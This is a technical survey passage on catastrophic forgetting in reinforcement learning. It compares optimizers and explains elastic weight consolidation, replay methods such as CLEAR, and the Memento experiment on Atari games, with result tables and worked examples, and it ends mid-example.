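*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tested how the number of gradient steps affects forgetting in PPO. On most of its tasks it split each batch of experience into 4, 8, 32 or 128 minibatches, with one gradient step per minibatch. The data, the number of passes over them and the learning rate stayed the same.

In seven of nine comparisons, agents that learned more also forgot more, by roughly the same amount. For example, an agent that reaches a score of 0.9 and later loses 0.5 would end at 0.4, the same score as an agent that reaches 0.6 and loses 0.2, even though the second agent forgot less. On a noisy version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent with the fewest gradient steps forgot little because it had hardly learned anything.

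Taking fewer steps limits how far the weights move, as a lower learning rate does, and here it led the agents to retain almost the same amount of performance. This is not quite a test of the learning rate, though, because smaller minibatches also make each gradient noisier.

Old data had a clearer effect in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where agents learned four ways of parking a simulated car for 500,000 steps each. PPO lost earlier skills after the task changed. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains on stored experience, kept them as long as it still stored enough samples from the earlier tasks. Agents did worse on diagonal and perpendicular parking when parallel parking came first, possibly because trying to learn it had biased their later learning.

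### The effective step

So far each update has used plain SGD, which moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. Many agents instead use an optimizer that transforms the gradient first, so the same learning rate can produce very different steps. Let *g* be the current gradient for one weight and *a* the learning rate.

Momentum replaces the gradient with a decaying sum of past gradients:

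$$m \leftarrow \beta m + g, \qquad \Delta w = -a\,m$$

With β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, the sum grows to ten times the gradient. RMSProp divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size:

$$s \leftarrow \beta s + (1-\beta)g^2, \qquad \Delta w = -a\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{s}+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. When the gradient is steady, each step eventually has a size of about *a*, whether the gradient is large or small. Adam combines both ideas by dividing a running average of gradients by the estimate of their typical size. It also corrects both averages for starting at zero.

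Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 0.01 and jumps to 1 when the context changes. The table gives the resulting steps as multiples of the learning rate. β is 0.9 for momentum and for Adam's average of gradients, and 0.999 for the averages of squared gradients.

| Optimizer | Before the change | First step after it | Tenth step after it | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
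| SGD with momentum | 0.1 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| RMSProp | 1 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Adam | 1 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 1 |

RMSProp's first step after the context changes is 30 times the learning rate because its estimate of the typical gradient size still comes almost entirely from the old context. Running two optimizers at the same learning rate therefore does not give them the same step size.

The difference also appears in large models. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon in reinforcement learning for language models. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, while Muon reshapes each update to a weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. At the same learning rate, AdamW moved the policy farther in KL divergence, and Muon's best learning rates were two to four times higher than AdamW's.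 For all four starting models, the optimizer with the lower divergence at its own best learning rate also led to less forgetting on average across six tasks.

### Four optimizers on the same digits

In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) tuned the learning rate separately for SGD, momentum, RMSProp and Adam, choosing for each the rate that completed the whole training sequence in the fewest steps. In their first test, a network with one hidden layer learned to recognize handwritten ones and twos, then threes and fours, and then each pair again. It saw one image at a time, and each of these four periods ended once its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps.

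Under this rule, every optimizer had learned both tasks about equally well before the retention test. Accuracy was about 96% on the first pair after the first period and about 97% on the second pair after the second period. The thesis behind the paper, *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks* (Ashley, 2020), gives the exact results, averaged over 500 runs. The relearning score is the length of the first period divided by the length of the third.

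| Optimizer | Steps to learn 1s and 2s | Steps to learn 3s and 4s | Accuracy on 1s and 2s after that | Steps to relearn 1s and 2s | Relearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 106 | 121 | 8% | 52 | 3.43 |
| SGD with momentum | 136 | 192 | 2% | 155 | 1.18 |
| RMSProp | 60 | 100 | 26% | 49 | 1.80 |
| Adam | 83 | 162 | 2% | 136 | 0.67 |

RMSProp learned fastest and retained the most, so its better retention did not come from learning less. Even so, it lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the first pair. The gap between optimizers widened with repetition. After a second period on threes and fours, accuracy on ones and twos was 78% with RMSProp, 51% with SGD, 20% with Adam and 15% with momentum.

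SGD has the best relearning score, mainly because it was slow to learn the digits the first time. RMSProp relearned them in slightly fewer steps than SGD. The score is an average of ratios, so runs with unusually large savings raised momentum's score above 1 even though it took longer on average to relearn the digits than to learn them.

Part of RMSProp's retention may also come from an implicit decay in its step size. In its common form, RMSProp starts its average of squared gradients at zero and does not correct for the resulting bias, which makes early steps larger. With a coefficient of 0.999 and gradients of constant size, the first step is about 32 times the learning rate and the 60th about four times. The network would then start its second task with much smaller steps than it took at the start of the first, similar to the schedule that Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed. Lowering the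 coefficient removes most of this decay, and Ashley and colleagues found that it also reduced retention.

Their test of momentum has a similar complication because it also varied the step size. More momentum caused more forgetting, but raising β from 0.81 to 0.99 at a fixed learning rate raises the eventual step under a steady gradient from about 5 to 100 times that rate.

On photographs of clothing, accuracy on the first pair of classes was below 0.1% after the same procedure with every optimizer. Relearning that pair took longer than learning it the first time, averaging 76 steps compared with 58 for SGD and 153 compared with 60 for Adam.

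Repetition helped more with the digits. Ashley continued the SGD experiment to eight periods, and the steps needed to learn ones and twos fell from 117 to 49, 27 and then 21. Learning all four digits together took 1,041 steps, while the first four alternating periods took 324 in total. But the alternating network had an easier target, because it only had to be accurate on the current pair. After four periods it recognized only 49% of the ones and twos.

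### Forgetting inside one control task

Ashley and colleagues also used Mountain Car and Acrobot. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum must swing its tip above a line. In both tasks, a fixed rule chose every action, and the network only learned to estimate how many steps remained before the goal. Each test had a single task, so retention and relearning did not apply, and the researchers used two other measures.

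Activation overlap is the average product of the hidden units' outputs for two inputs *x* and *y*:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i(x)\,h_i(y)$$

It extends the feature overlap of the two-weight example to a network that learns its own features. Pairwise interference measures the effect of one update directly. If *J* is the error and an update on *y* changes the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, then

$$PI(x,y) = J(\theta_{t+1};x) - J(\theta_t;x)$$

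A positive value means that learning from *y* increased the error on *x*. In the two-weight example, the first step in B raised half the squared error in A by 0.115 at a learning rate of 0.5 and by 0.00115 at 0.05. Small steps therefore score better on pairwise interference, even if the agent needs many more of them to learn the same thing.

The table ranks the optimizers from least forgetting (1) to most (4), with equal numbers for ties.

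| Test and measure | SGD | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, retention | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Digits, relearning | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Digits, activation overlap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Digits, pairwise interference | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Mountain Car, activation overlap | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mountain Car, pairwise interference | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Acrobot, activation overlap | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
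| Acrobot, pairwise interference | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

On the digits, RMSProp had the second-highest activation overlap but the best retention, so overlap alone cannot explain forgetting. In Mountain Car, Adam had the most overlap but tied for the least interference, while SGD had the most interference.

Interference did not predict how well the networks learned either. In Acrobot, RMSProp gave by far the most accurate value estimates although it tied for the worst interference, and Adam overtook SGD after about 250 episodes. Some change to earlier estimates may be necessary for learning. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found forgetting throughout training even in a value-based agent that only had to balance a pole on a cart. Across the paper's tests, moderate forgetting made learning more efficient.

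Ashley and colleagues advised using plain SGD instead of Adam when forgetting is a concern, because Adam ranked in the top two only once. They also noted that their networks were shallow and that they had not tested agents that choose their own actions.

### Later tests of the advice against Adam

Experiments since 2021 do not support a general preference for SGD. In *How Weight Resampling and Optimizers Shape the Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained image network and trained it on 100 new classes of handwritten characters, one class after another. After one pass through the sequence, accuracy was 65.5% with SGD (including momentum) and 28.0% with Adam. After two more passes, it was 76.7% with SGD and 85.8% with Adam.

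With only the last layer trained, a network using Adam at a low learning rate kept improving on a class after training on it had ended. SGD with comparable momentum showed almost none of this effect, so momentum alone does not explain it, and the reason remains unclear. Which optimizer looks better thus depends partly on whether and how often old tasks return.

In language models, forgetting also depends on the optimizer used in earlier training. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found that fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining caused less forgetting than using a different one, with equal or better performance on the new task. They attribute this to the optimizer's effect on the network's internal activations, which determines what kinds of later update do the least damage.

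*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) found that fine-tuning with Muon-based methods caused 1.6 to 2.1 times as much forgetting as AdamW. SGD-based methods caused the least forgetting, but the paper excludes them from the comparison because their models started with a clearly higher loss and so had less knowledge to lose. It also notes that switching to Muon after pretraining with AdamW may explain some of Muon's forgetting.

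Muon did much better in *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026), which trained small added matrices on a sequence of tasks. Plain training with Muon matched or outperformed two methods designed to prevent forgetting. Measurements of the actual update sizes ruled out step size as the explanation, so an optimizer can affect retention through the direction of its updates as well as their size.

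### Changing only the learning rate

Ashley and colleagues also varied each optimizer's learning rate on the digits while keeping its other settings fixed. The rate had a large effect on retention and relearning, but similar rates gave similar results. A slightly wrong rate is therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps between optimizers.

Different layers of one network can also need different learning rates. Frati and colleagues made two copies of a network, gave one of them a new random last layer, and trained both on the same data with Adam at ten learning rates. At higher rates, the two last layers became similar sooner but then drifted apart again. The earlier layers, which started identical, also drifted apart faster at higher rates. A high rate helped the new layer recover, but a low rate preserved what the earlier layers had learned.

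### Overwriting without a neural network

An agent can forget even without a neural network. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. The agent learned to cross a network of paths in as few steps as possible, training for 2,500 episodes on one map and then 2,500 on an altered map, with a fixed learning rate of 0.1.

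Most states kept their labels when the map changed, and actions meant "left", "right" or "back" relative to the direction of arrival. The same action in the same state could therefore lead somewhere else on the new map. The table had no separate entries for the two maps, so new values replaced old ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry moves about 90% of the way from its old value to a fixed new one in 22 updates. A lower rate would only delay this, as it did for the agent that could not tell its contexts apart. Entries that the agent never updated on the new map would keep their old values, whereas a neural network's values for the same states and actions could change too.

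Graham ran 100 trials at each of three map sizes, with ten degrees of alteration, to test whether similar tasks cause more forgetting. The number of steps needed on the original map sometimes changed by thousands. On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar maps. As the maps became less alike, it fell to about half that level and then rose again. The largest size showed no such pattern, and Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own.

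In deep networks, by contrast, studies that Graham cites found the most forgetting between tasks of intermediate similarity, which agrees with the theory for two linear tasks. Graham's method may have hidden a similar effect, because very similar and very different maps were rare and the similarity measure captured the structure of the paths only indirectly. The forgetting score also counted improvement on the old map as forgetting, because it was the absolute change in the number of steps.

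The agent chose its actions partly at random during tests, which added noise to the results. With Graham's settings, an agent with perfectly learned values would choose the good action only about 39% of the time when it was 20 steps from the goal and its two other actions led away, compared with 33% by chance. Two tests of the same agent could therefore differ greatly in length even if it had forgotten nothing between them.

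## Atari games learned one after another

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a single network on ten Atari 2600 games in turn. The experiment made forgetting well known in deep reinforcement learning. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last four screen images and estimates the return of each joystick action. They drew the ten games at random from 19 that a DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames when trained on each game separately.

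The agent played ten games one at a time, for a long stretch each, and returned to each game several times in random order. Kirkpatrick and colleagues regularly tested it on all ten games without letting it learn from the tests. They repeated the experiment with ten sets of games and four random seeds per set.

An agent's total score is the sum of its scores on the ten games, each scaled so that random play gives 0 and human level gives 1, and capped at 1. Under plain training, the total stayed below 1 out of 10 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to important weights, the agent learned several games. The two totals began to differ when training returned to games that EWC already protected. The EWC agent still scored less than ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

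Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00025, which they took from earlier single-game work without tuning it. The experiment therefore does not show how much a lower rate alone would have reduced forgetting.

### Deriving the penalty

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be independent data from games A and B, and let $w$ be the network's weights. Then

$$\log p(w|D_A,D_B) = \log p(D_B|w) + \log p(w|D_A) + \text{constant}$$

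The first term on the right is the negative of the loss in B, which ordinary training already minimizes. The second term contains everything that the data from A imply about the weights. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a deep network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it by a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on $w^*$, the weights at the end of training in A. They treat the weights as independent of one another and give weight *i* a precision, the inverse of its variance, of $F_i$. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so the most probable weights are those that minimize

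$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

The factor λ sets how much the old game counts against the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose 400 after a search.

$F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight *i*. Its exact definition, as given by van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{w^*}(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y|x)}{\partial w_i}\Big|_{w=w^*}\right)^2\right]$$

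The Fisher information for weight *i* is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an output *y* changes with that weight. To estimate it, one samples inputs *x* from game A and draws each *y* from the trained network's own probabilities for that input. A weight that hardly affects the outputs gets a value near zero.

Near a minimum, $F_i$ also equals the curvature of A's loss along weight *i*, so the penalty is the curvature term from the worked example, except that it leaves out interactions between weights. It is also λ times the approximate KL divergence between the network's old and new outputs on A's data.

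A third game adds another penalty of the same form. A sum of parabolas is a parabola, so the agent needs to store only two extra numbers per weight, however many games it has played.

Each gradient step with learning rate *a* now has two parts:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - a\,\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial w_i} - a\lambda F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)$$

The first part learns game B, and the second pulls the weight back towards its old value.

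### A spring compared with a lower learning rate

Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe EWC as slowing down learning on the weights that matter for old tasks, but their comparison of the penalty to a spring is more exact. Immediately after the switch to B, every weight is still at its old value, so the spring exerts no pull and the first step is as large as it would be without the penalty. The pull grows as the weight moves away. If B's gradient on weight *i* stays at $g$, the weight settles $g/(\lambda F_i)$ away from its old value, a distance that does not depend on the learning rate.

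A lower learning rate shortens the first training step on a new game but only delays the loss of old knowledge. A spring-like penalty on changes to important weights leaves that first step unchanged, but it can hold those weights in place through any amount of further training.

EWC can be applied to the two-weight agent from the worked example. After training in context A, its weights are (1, 0). It then trains in B, whose features are (0.6, 0.8) and whose reward is −1. If the reward has random noise with a variance of 1, the Fisher information of each weight is the square of its feature. In A that gives 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so EWC's penalty acts only on the first. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first step takes A's value from 1 to 0.52, the same as without EWC. The second step leaves it at 0.52, because the penalty now cancels B's effect on the first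 weight. After that, A's value rises again while the second weight keeps changing to fit B's reward.

| Training in B | Steps until B's value is −0.90 | A's value at that point | B's value in the long run | A's value in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, learning rate 0.5 | 4 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.04 |
| Plain, learning rate 0.05 | about 54 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.04 |
| EWC, learning rate 0.5 | 10 | 0.91 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
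| EWC, learning rate 0.05 | about 103 | 0.90 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal springs on both weights, learning rate 0.5 | never | – | −0.20 | 0.52 |

EWC needs 2.5 times as many steps as plain training at the higher learning rate and about 1.9 times as many at the lower one, but it preserves A when B is learned equally well, which a lower learning rate cannot do here. Penalizing changes to both weights equally stops the agent from learning B at all. Kirkpatrick and colleagues likewise found, on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, that an equal penalty on every weight protected the first task fairly well but left the network unable to learn the second properly, while EWC allowed it to learn both. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows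 new learning.

The example favors EWC because A depends on only one weight. Suppose the agent learns B first, moving its weights from (0, 0) to (−0.6, −0.8), and then trains in A. B's value depends on a combination of both weights, so the agent could preserve it by lowering the second weight as the first rises. But the EWC penalty has no term linking the two weights, and A's data never move the second one. With λ = 1, the agent ends with a value of 0.58 for A, where the reward is 1, and −0.29 for B, where it is −1. Plain training stopped when A's value reached 0.58 would also leave B at −0.29, so in this order EWC retains more of B than full plain training only because it learns less of A.

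Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of a similar weakness in the Atari network. They trained an agent on one game, such as Breakout, and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that was smaller on weights with high Fisher information did less harm than equal noise on all weights, so the measure identifies important weights. But noise confined to directions that should not have affected the output did as much harm as the Fisher-scaled noise. The penalty apparently lets some weights change freely even though the old game still depends on them.

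### When the spring overshoots

Without any gradient from B, one step multiplies a weight's distance from its old value by $1 - a\lambda F_i$. The weight overshoots its old value if $a\lambda F_i$ is greater than 1, and each overshoot is larger than the last if it is greater than 2. In the two-weight example with a learning rate of 0.5 and λ = 5, the product is 2.5, and A's value goes from 1 to 0.52, 1.48, −0.06 and 2.63 in the first four steps. The same penalty is stable at a learning rate of 0.05. Raising λ to protect old tasks can therefore require a lower learning rate.

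Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, ran into this problem with image-recognition networks. When they added up the Fisher information from successive batches of classes, the values could only grow, and a large λ could make training diverge. They averaged the values instead and capped them at 0.001. The largest λ that avoids overshooting is then one divided by the product of the learning rate and the cap. At a learning rate of 0.01, that would be 100,000. This limit does not apply to Kirkpatrick and colleagues' agent, because they used RMSProp, which rescales the gradient.

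Penalty strengths (λ) from different papers are not comparable either, because the best value depends on how the Fisher information is calculated. Van de Ven tested five ways of calculating it on image tasks. A common shortcut, which squares the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient, needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. On a sequence of photograph tasks, final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 83.4% with the shortcut and 69.5% without EWC.

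### What EWC costs

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that, besides the EWC penalty, the complete Atari system relied on scheduled blocks of play, a model that recognized the current game, separate replay stores for each game and some game-specific parameters. The recognition model compared the screen's pixels with what it had seen before and created a new game label when nothing matched. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues supplied the true labels instead, the scores improved only modestly. EWC still needs to know when a game ends, because that is when it calculates the Fisher information and sets the penalty for that game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also turned the penalty on only after 20 million frames in a game.

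The memory overhead is small. The layer sizes that Kirkpatrick and colleagues give imply about 6.5 million weights, so storing two extra four-byte numbers per weight takes about 50 megabytes.

*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) found that agents trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) learned new games much less well than agents under plain training. The agents were trained on six Atari games: Space Invaders, Krull, Beam Rider, Hero, Star Gunner and Ms. Pac-Man. After one to five earlier games, EWC agents scored only 50–55% as much on a new game as an agent trained on that game alone. Agents under plain training scored 98–125% as much, so earlier games often helped them.

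Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the accumulated penalties leave the network too little freedom. Their online EWC weakens old penalties by multiplying the stored Fisher information by a factor γ below 1 before adding that of the latest task, and it centres every penalty on the latest weights. It did no better on new Atari games, scoring 49–57%. When games recurred, however, a lower γ could raise overall scores, because more forgetting left more room to improve on the next visit.

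Progress & Compress (P&C) separates learning a new game from retaining old ones. One network learns the new game without an EWC penalty, and a second network then learns to imitate it under online EWC. When its weights were reinitialized before each game, the first network reached 125–129% of the single-game score on new games. The method requires a second network, plus an additional training phase for every game.

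### CLEAR changes the data

CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay) trains on a mix of new and stored experience, without adjusting the learning rate or constraining individual weights. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) built it on IMPALA, a system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to one learning network. In most of their experiments, half of each batch was new experience and half was stored.

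Old experience poses a problem for an agent that learns a policy, because it shows the results of actions that an earlier policy chose. CLEAR corrects for this with V-Trace, a method that weights each action by

$$\rho = \min\left(\bar\rho,\; \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\right)$$

where μ is the old policy, π the current one and $\bar\rho$ a fixed cap. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the current one would take it with probability 0.1, the action counts for a fifth as much. The cap prevents an action that the old policy rarely took from dominating an update.

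CLEAR also adds two cloning losses on the replayed half. One is the KL divergence from the old policy to the current one, and the other is the squared difference between the old and current value estimates. These losses keep the network's outputs on old experience close to their earlier values, even if the weights change a lot.

Replay uses the old data to compute directly how the old loss changes, so it does not need EWC's approximation. In the two-weight example, an agent that replays B while it learns A reaches (1, −2) and solves both contexts, whereas EWC failed with the same order.

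Rolnick and colleagues first tested CLEAR on three tasks in DMLab, a set of three-dimensional mazes. A network trained on all three at once did about as well as three separate networks, so the tasks did not conflict. When the tasks came one after another, plain training averaged 18.0, 5.0 and 10.9 on the three tasks over the whole run. CLEAR averaged 31.4, 8.0 and 18.1, close to the separate networks' 29.2, 8.8 and 19.9. Without the cloning losses, it averaged 28.7, 7.8 and 16.6, so replay with the off-policy correction accounts for most of the gain.

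One experiment measured adaptation by inserting a fourth task at different points in the sequence. CLEAR learned this task equally well whether it came early or late. An agent trained only on replayed data learned it clearly worse the later it came, because new experience then made up a smaller share of the replay buffer. CLEAR's use of fresh on-policy data thus kept adaptation fast, while replay protected the old tasks.

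CLEAR's main drawback is the memory it needs. It normally stored half of all the frames in a run, although Rolnick and colleagues found that storing just 5 million of 900 million frames caused only slightly more forgetting. CLEAR needs no task labels or boundaries. It could do harm if old behaviour became wrong, for instance if the same actions began to have different effects, as in Graham's altered maps.

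### Scores on the six games

Rolnick and colleagues then compared CLEAR with EWC and P&C on the six games that Schwarz and colleagues had used. CLEAR trained on a mixture of 75% new and 25% replayed experience. The agents cycled through the games, and the scores are averages over all of training.

| Game | Plain training | EWC | P&C | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 346 | 549 | 455 | 427 |
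| Krull | 5,512 | 5,353 | 7,025 | 8,845 |
| Beam Rider | 953 | 433 | 743 | 585 |
| Hero | 2,737 | 4,499 | 3,433 | 8,106 |
| Star Gunner | 1,065 | 704 | 1,262 | 992 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 754 | 640 | 925 | 1,223 |

CLEAR did better than EWC on five games, while CLEAR and P&C each beat the other on three. EWC scored below plain training on four games. The plain agent forgot a great deal, but it relearned each game so quickly that its average score over time often stayed higher. That average reflects fast relearning, which a test at the end of training would not measure.

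Powers and colleagues rebuilt these methods for their CORA benchmark. They ran two cycles of the six games instead of five cycles because they lacked computing power, and trained for 50 million frames on each game in each cycle. All agents used a learning rate of 0.0004, so differences in learning rate cannot explain the results. The last row shows forgetting, measured as the average drop in an earlier game's score caused by training on each later game during the first cycle, as a fraction of the best score. The other rows show scores at the end of training.

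| Measure | Plain training | EWC | Online EWC | P&C | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 248 | 654 | 240 | 209 | 1,767 |
| Krull | 1,250 | 2,211 | 1,714 | 157 | 6,543 |
| Beam Rider | 426 | 459 | 492 | 628 | 2,003 |
| Hero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 289 | 33,604 |
| Star Gunner | 3,496 | 140 | 3,422 | 37,515 | 56,366 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,104 | 202 | 2,172 | 996 | 3,536 |
| Forgetting score | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

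EWC had the lowest forgetting score, but CLEAR played every game far better than EWC did. EWC kept some of its early skill at Space Invaders and Krull but failed to learn the later games. On Ms. Pac-Man, which every agent had just finished training on, EWC scored a tenth as much as plain training. Much of its low forgetting therefore came from learning less. CLEAR forgot a little more than EWC but far less than plain training, and it learned the last game best.

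Online EWC learned Ms. Pac-Man about as well as plain training and forgot almost as much. The gradual weakening of its penalties from earlier games may not be the cause, because Powers and colleagues also used a λ of 175 for online EWC and 10,000 for EWC, with the Fisher information on different scales.

The comparison with P&C is also uneven. Powers and colleagues split the usual number of frames between P&C's two phases, whereas the original experiments gave each phase the full number. CLEAR was handicapped too, because it could store only 25 million frames instead of the 750 million that Rolnick and colleagues used. It still did better than in the original paper on almost every game, possibly because of the newer version of IMPALA. Even the smaller store would take about 176 gigabytes if it held every frame as an uncompressed 84-by-84 greyscale image, thousands of times as much memory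 as EWC's extra numbers need.

### Later comparisons

These scores are from agents of 2016 to 2021, so their absolute values are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. Researchers still test agents on sequences of Atari games, for example in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Agents trained with EWC have also struggled to learn new tasks in other settings, including COOM's Doom tasks. EWC does not always prevent forgetting either. On the simulated parking tasks in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, PPO had a backward transfer of −0.90 without EWC. Adding EWC reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it, and changing λ or γ made little difference. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports the same pattern and notes that methods which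 prevent forgetting on digit tasks tend to work less well in reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have reduced EWC's dependence on task boundaries. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) recalculates the Fisher information every 10,000 steps, whether or not the task has changed. It tested five penalty strengths from 12 to 175, and 25 worked best.

The choice between EWC, whose penalties for changing weights are permanent, and online EWC, whose penalties fade, matters more with longer sequences of tasks. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn together, compared the two methods on sequences of 20 tasks. Online EWC had higher forward transfer at every level of difficulty. As the tasks became harder, forgetting increased under online EWC and decreased under EWC.

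## Forgetting within a single game

In the Atari sequences, an experimenter decided when to switch games. An agent can create a similar sequence by itself within one game. At first it sees only the opening screens. As it improves, it reaches later screens, which take up a growing share of its training data. This progress changes the context, although the rules and rewards stay the same.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the similarity of successive observations causes interference on a single task, as do shifting data and moving targets. They illustrate the problem with a grid world of two unconnected rooms, where the best route through one is the reverse of the best route through the other. They trained a DQN agent in the first room and moved it to the second a third of the way through training. Its performance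 in the first room collapsed, even though each observation included the room's number. A linear agent with separate features for each room forgot nothing.

### The Memento experiment

Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, tested whether interference holds agents back even when they train on a single game. They began with Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are rare and the player explores a temple full of traps. Their agent was Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, with an added bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. It soon scored 6,600 points and then stopped improving.

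They then copied the agent's network and trained the copy separately, starting every episode at the position where the first agent had stalled. This second agent, which they called Memento, got past the obstacle and scored up to 14,500. A new agent with random initial weights also made progress from that position. The first agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau, so Fedus and colleagues conclude that the agent had explored far enough but could not learn the later part of the game without getting worse at the earlier part.

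They repeated the test across the whole Atari suite with a Rainbow agent that had no exploration bonus. Each Memento agent started from the point where an earlier agent had reached its highest score in a sampled episode. To check whether extra training or a larger network could explain the gains, they also trained standard agents for twice as long and with twice the network capacity.

| Agent compared with standard Rainbow | Median improvement |
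|---|---|
| Memento, one starting position | 25.0% |
| Memento, several starting positions | 11.9% |
| Standard agent, twice the training | 3.3% |
| Standard agent, twice the network capacity | 7.4% |

The paper's appendix reports no median improvement from the larger network, but either figure is well below Memento's. Memento improved the score in 75% of the games with Rainbow and in 74% with plain DQN, where the median gain was 17%.

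The controls rule out training time and network size as the main explanations, but the Memento agent also gets more practice on the later part of the game. It spends every episode there, whereas a standard agent must first survive the opening. Some of the gain may come from this extra practice and not from the absence of interference. Training one network from both starting positions would help separate the two effects, because the network would get the extra practice but still have to remember the opening.

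### Prediction errors in other parts of the game

Fedus and colleagues also measured interference more directly. They divided each game into contexts by the current score, trained the network on experience from one context, and recorded how its prediction errors changed in the others. The prediction error is the difference between the agent's value estimate and its training target. They kept the network that supplies the targets fixed during each measurement, so changes in the targets could not cause the changes in error.

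In Pong, training in one context usually reduced the errors in all the others. The same was mostly true in Qbert, except that training elsewhere consistently increased the error in the opening context. Memento had made little progress in either game but a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where training in any of the first five contexts increased the errors in the other four. Breakout also showed interference, and training on later contexts harmed earlier ones more than the reverse. These four games support the link between interference and Memento's gains, but Fedus and colleagues chose them knowing how Memento had performed.

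The mixture of contexts sampled from replay shifted during training. Rainbow samples experience with large prediction errors more often, and in Montezuma's Revenge it trained almost entirely on the first context, then on several, and later mostly on the last. The mixture kept fluctuating after the agent had discovered all five. Uniform sampling would not remove such shifts completely, because an agent that struggles in a new area produces a lot of experience there.

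### Pretrained agents that forget before they arrive

The same problem can destroy skills that an agent brings to a game from earlier training. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) divide a game's states into close ones, which the agent easily reaches from the start, and far ones, which it can reach only through the close ones. They describe two ways fine-tuning can damage the agent's behaviour in the far states.

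In a *state coverage gap*, the pretrained agent performs well in the far states but not in the close ones, and it forgets the far states while learning the close ones. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the pretrained agent is a slightly flawed copy of a policy that works throughout the game. Its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the far states, and correcting those errors in the close states can damage its behaviour in the far ones.

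A small two-room example shows how a state coverage gap leads to forgetting. To cross room 1, an agent must move right ten times in a row. To cross room 2, which lies behind it, the agent must move left ten times in a row. A wrong move ends the episode. The policy has one weight for each room, *x* and *y*, and a shared weight *b* that favours moving right. The probabilities of a correct move are

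$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+b)}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y-b)}}$$

Suppose pretraining in room 2 has moved the weights from zero to *x* = 0, *y* = 1.5 and *b* = −1.5. The agent then moves correctly 95% of the time in room 2 and crosses it in 62% of attempts. In room 1 it moves correctly only 18% of the time and almost never crosses it.

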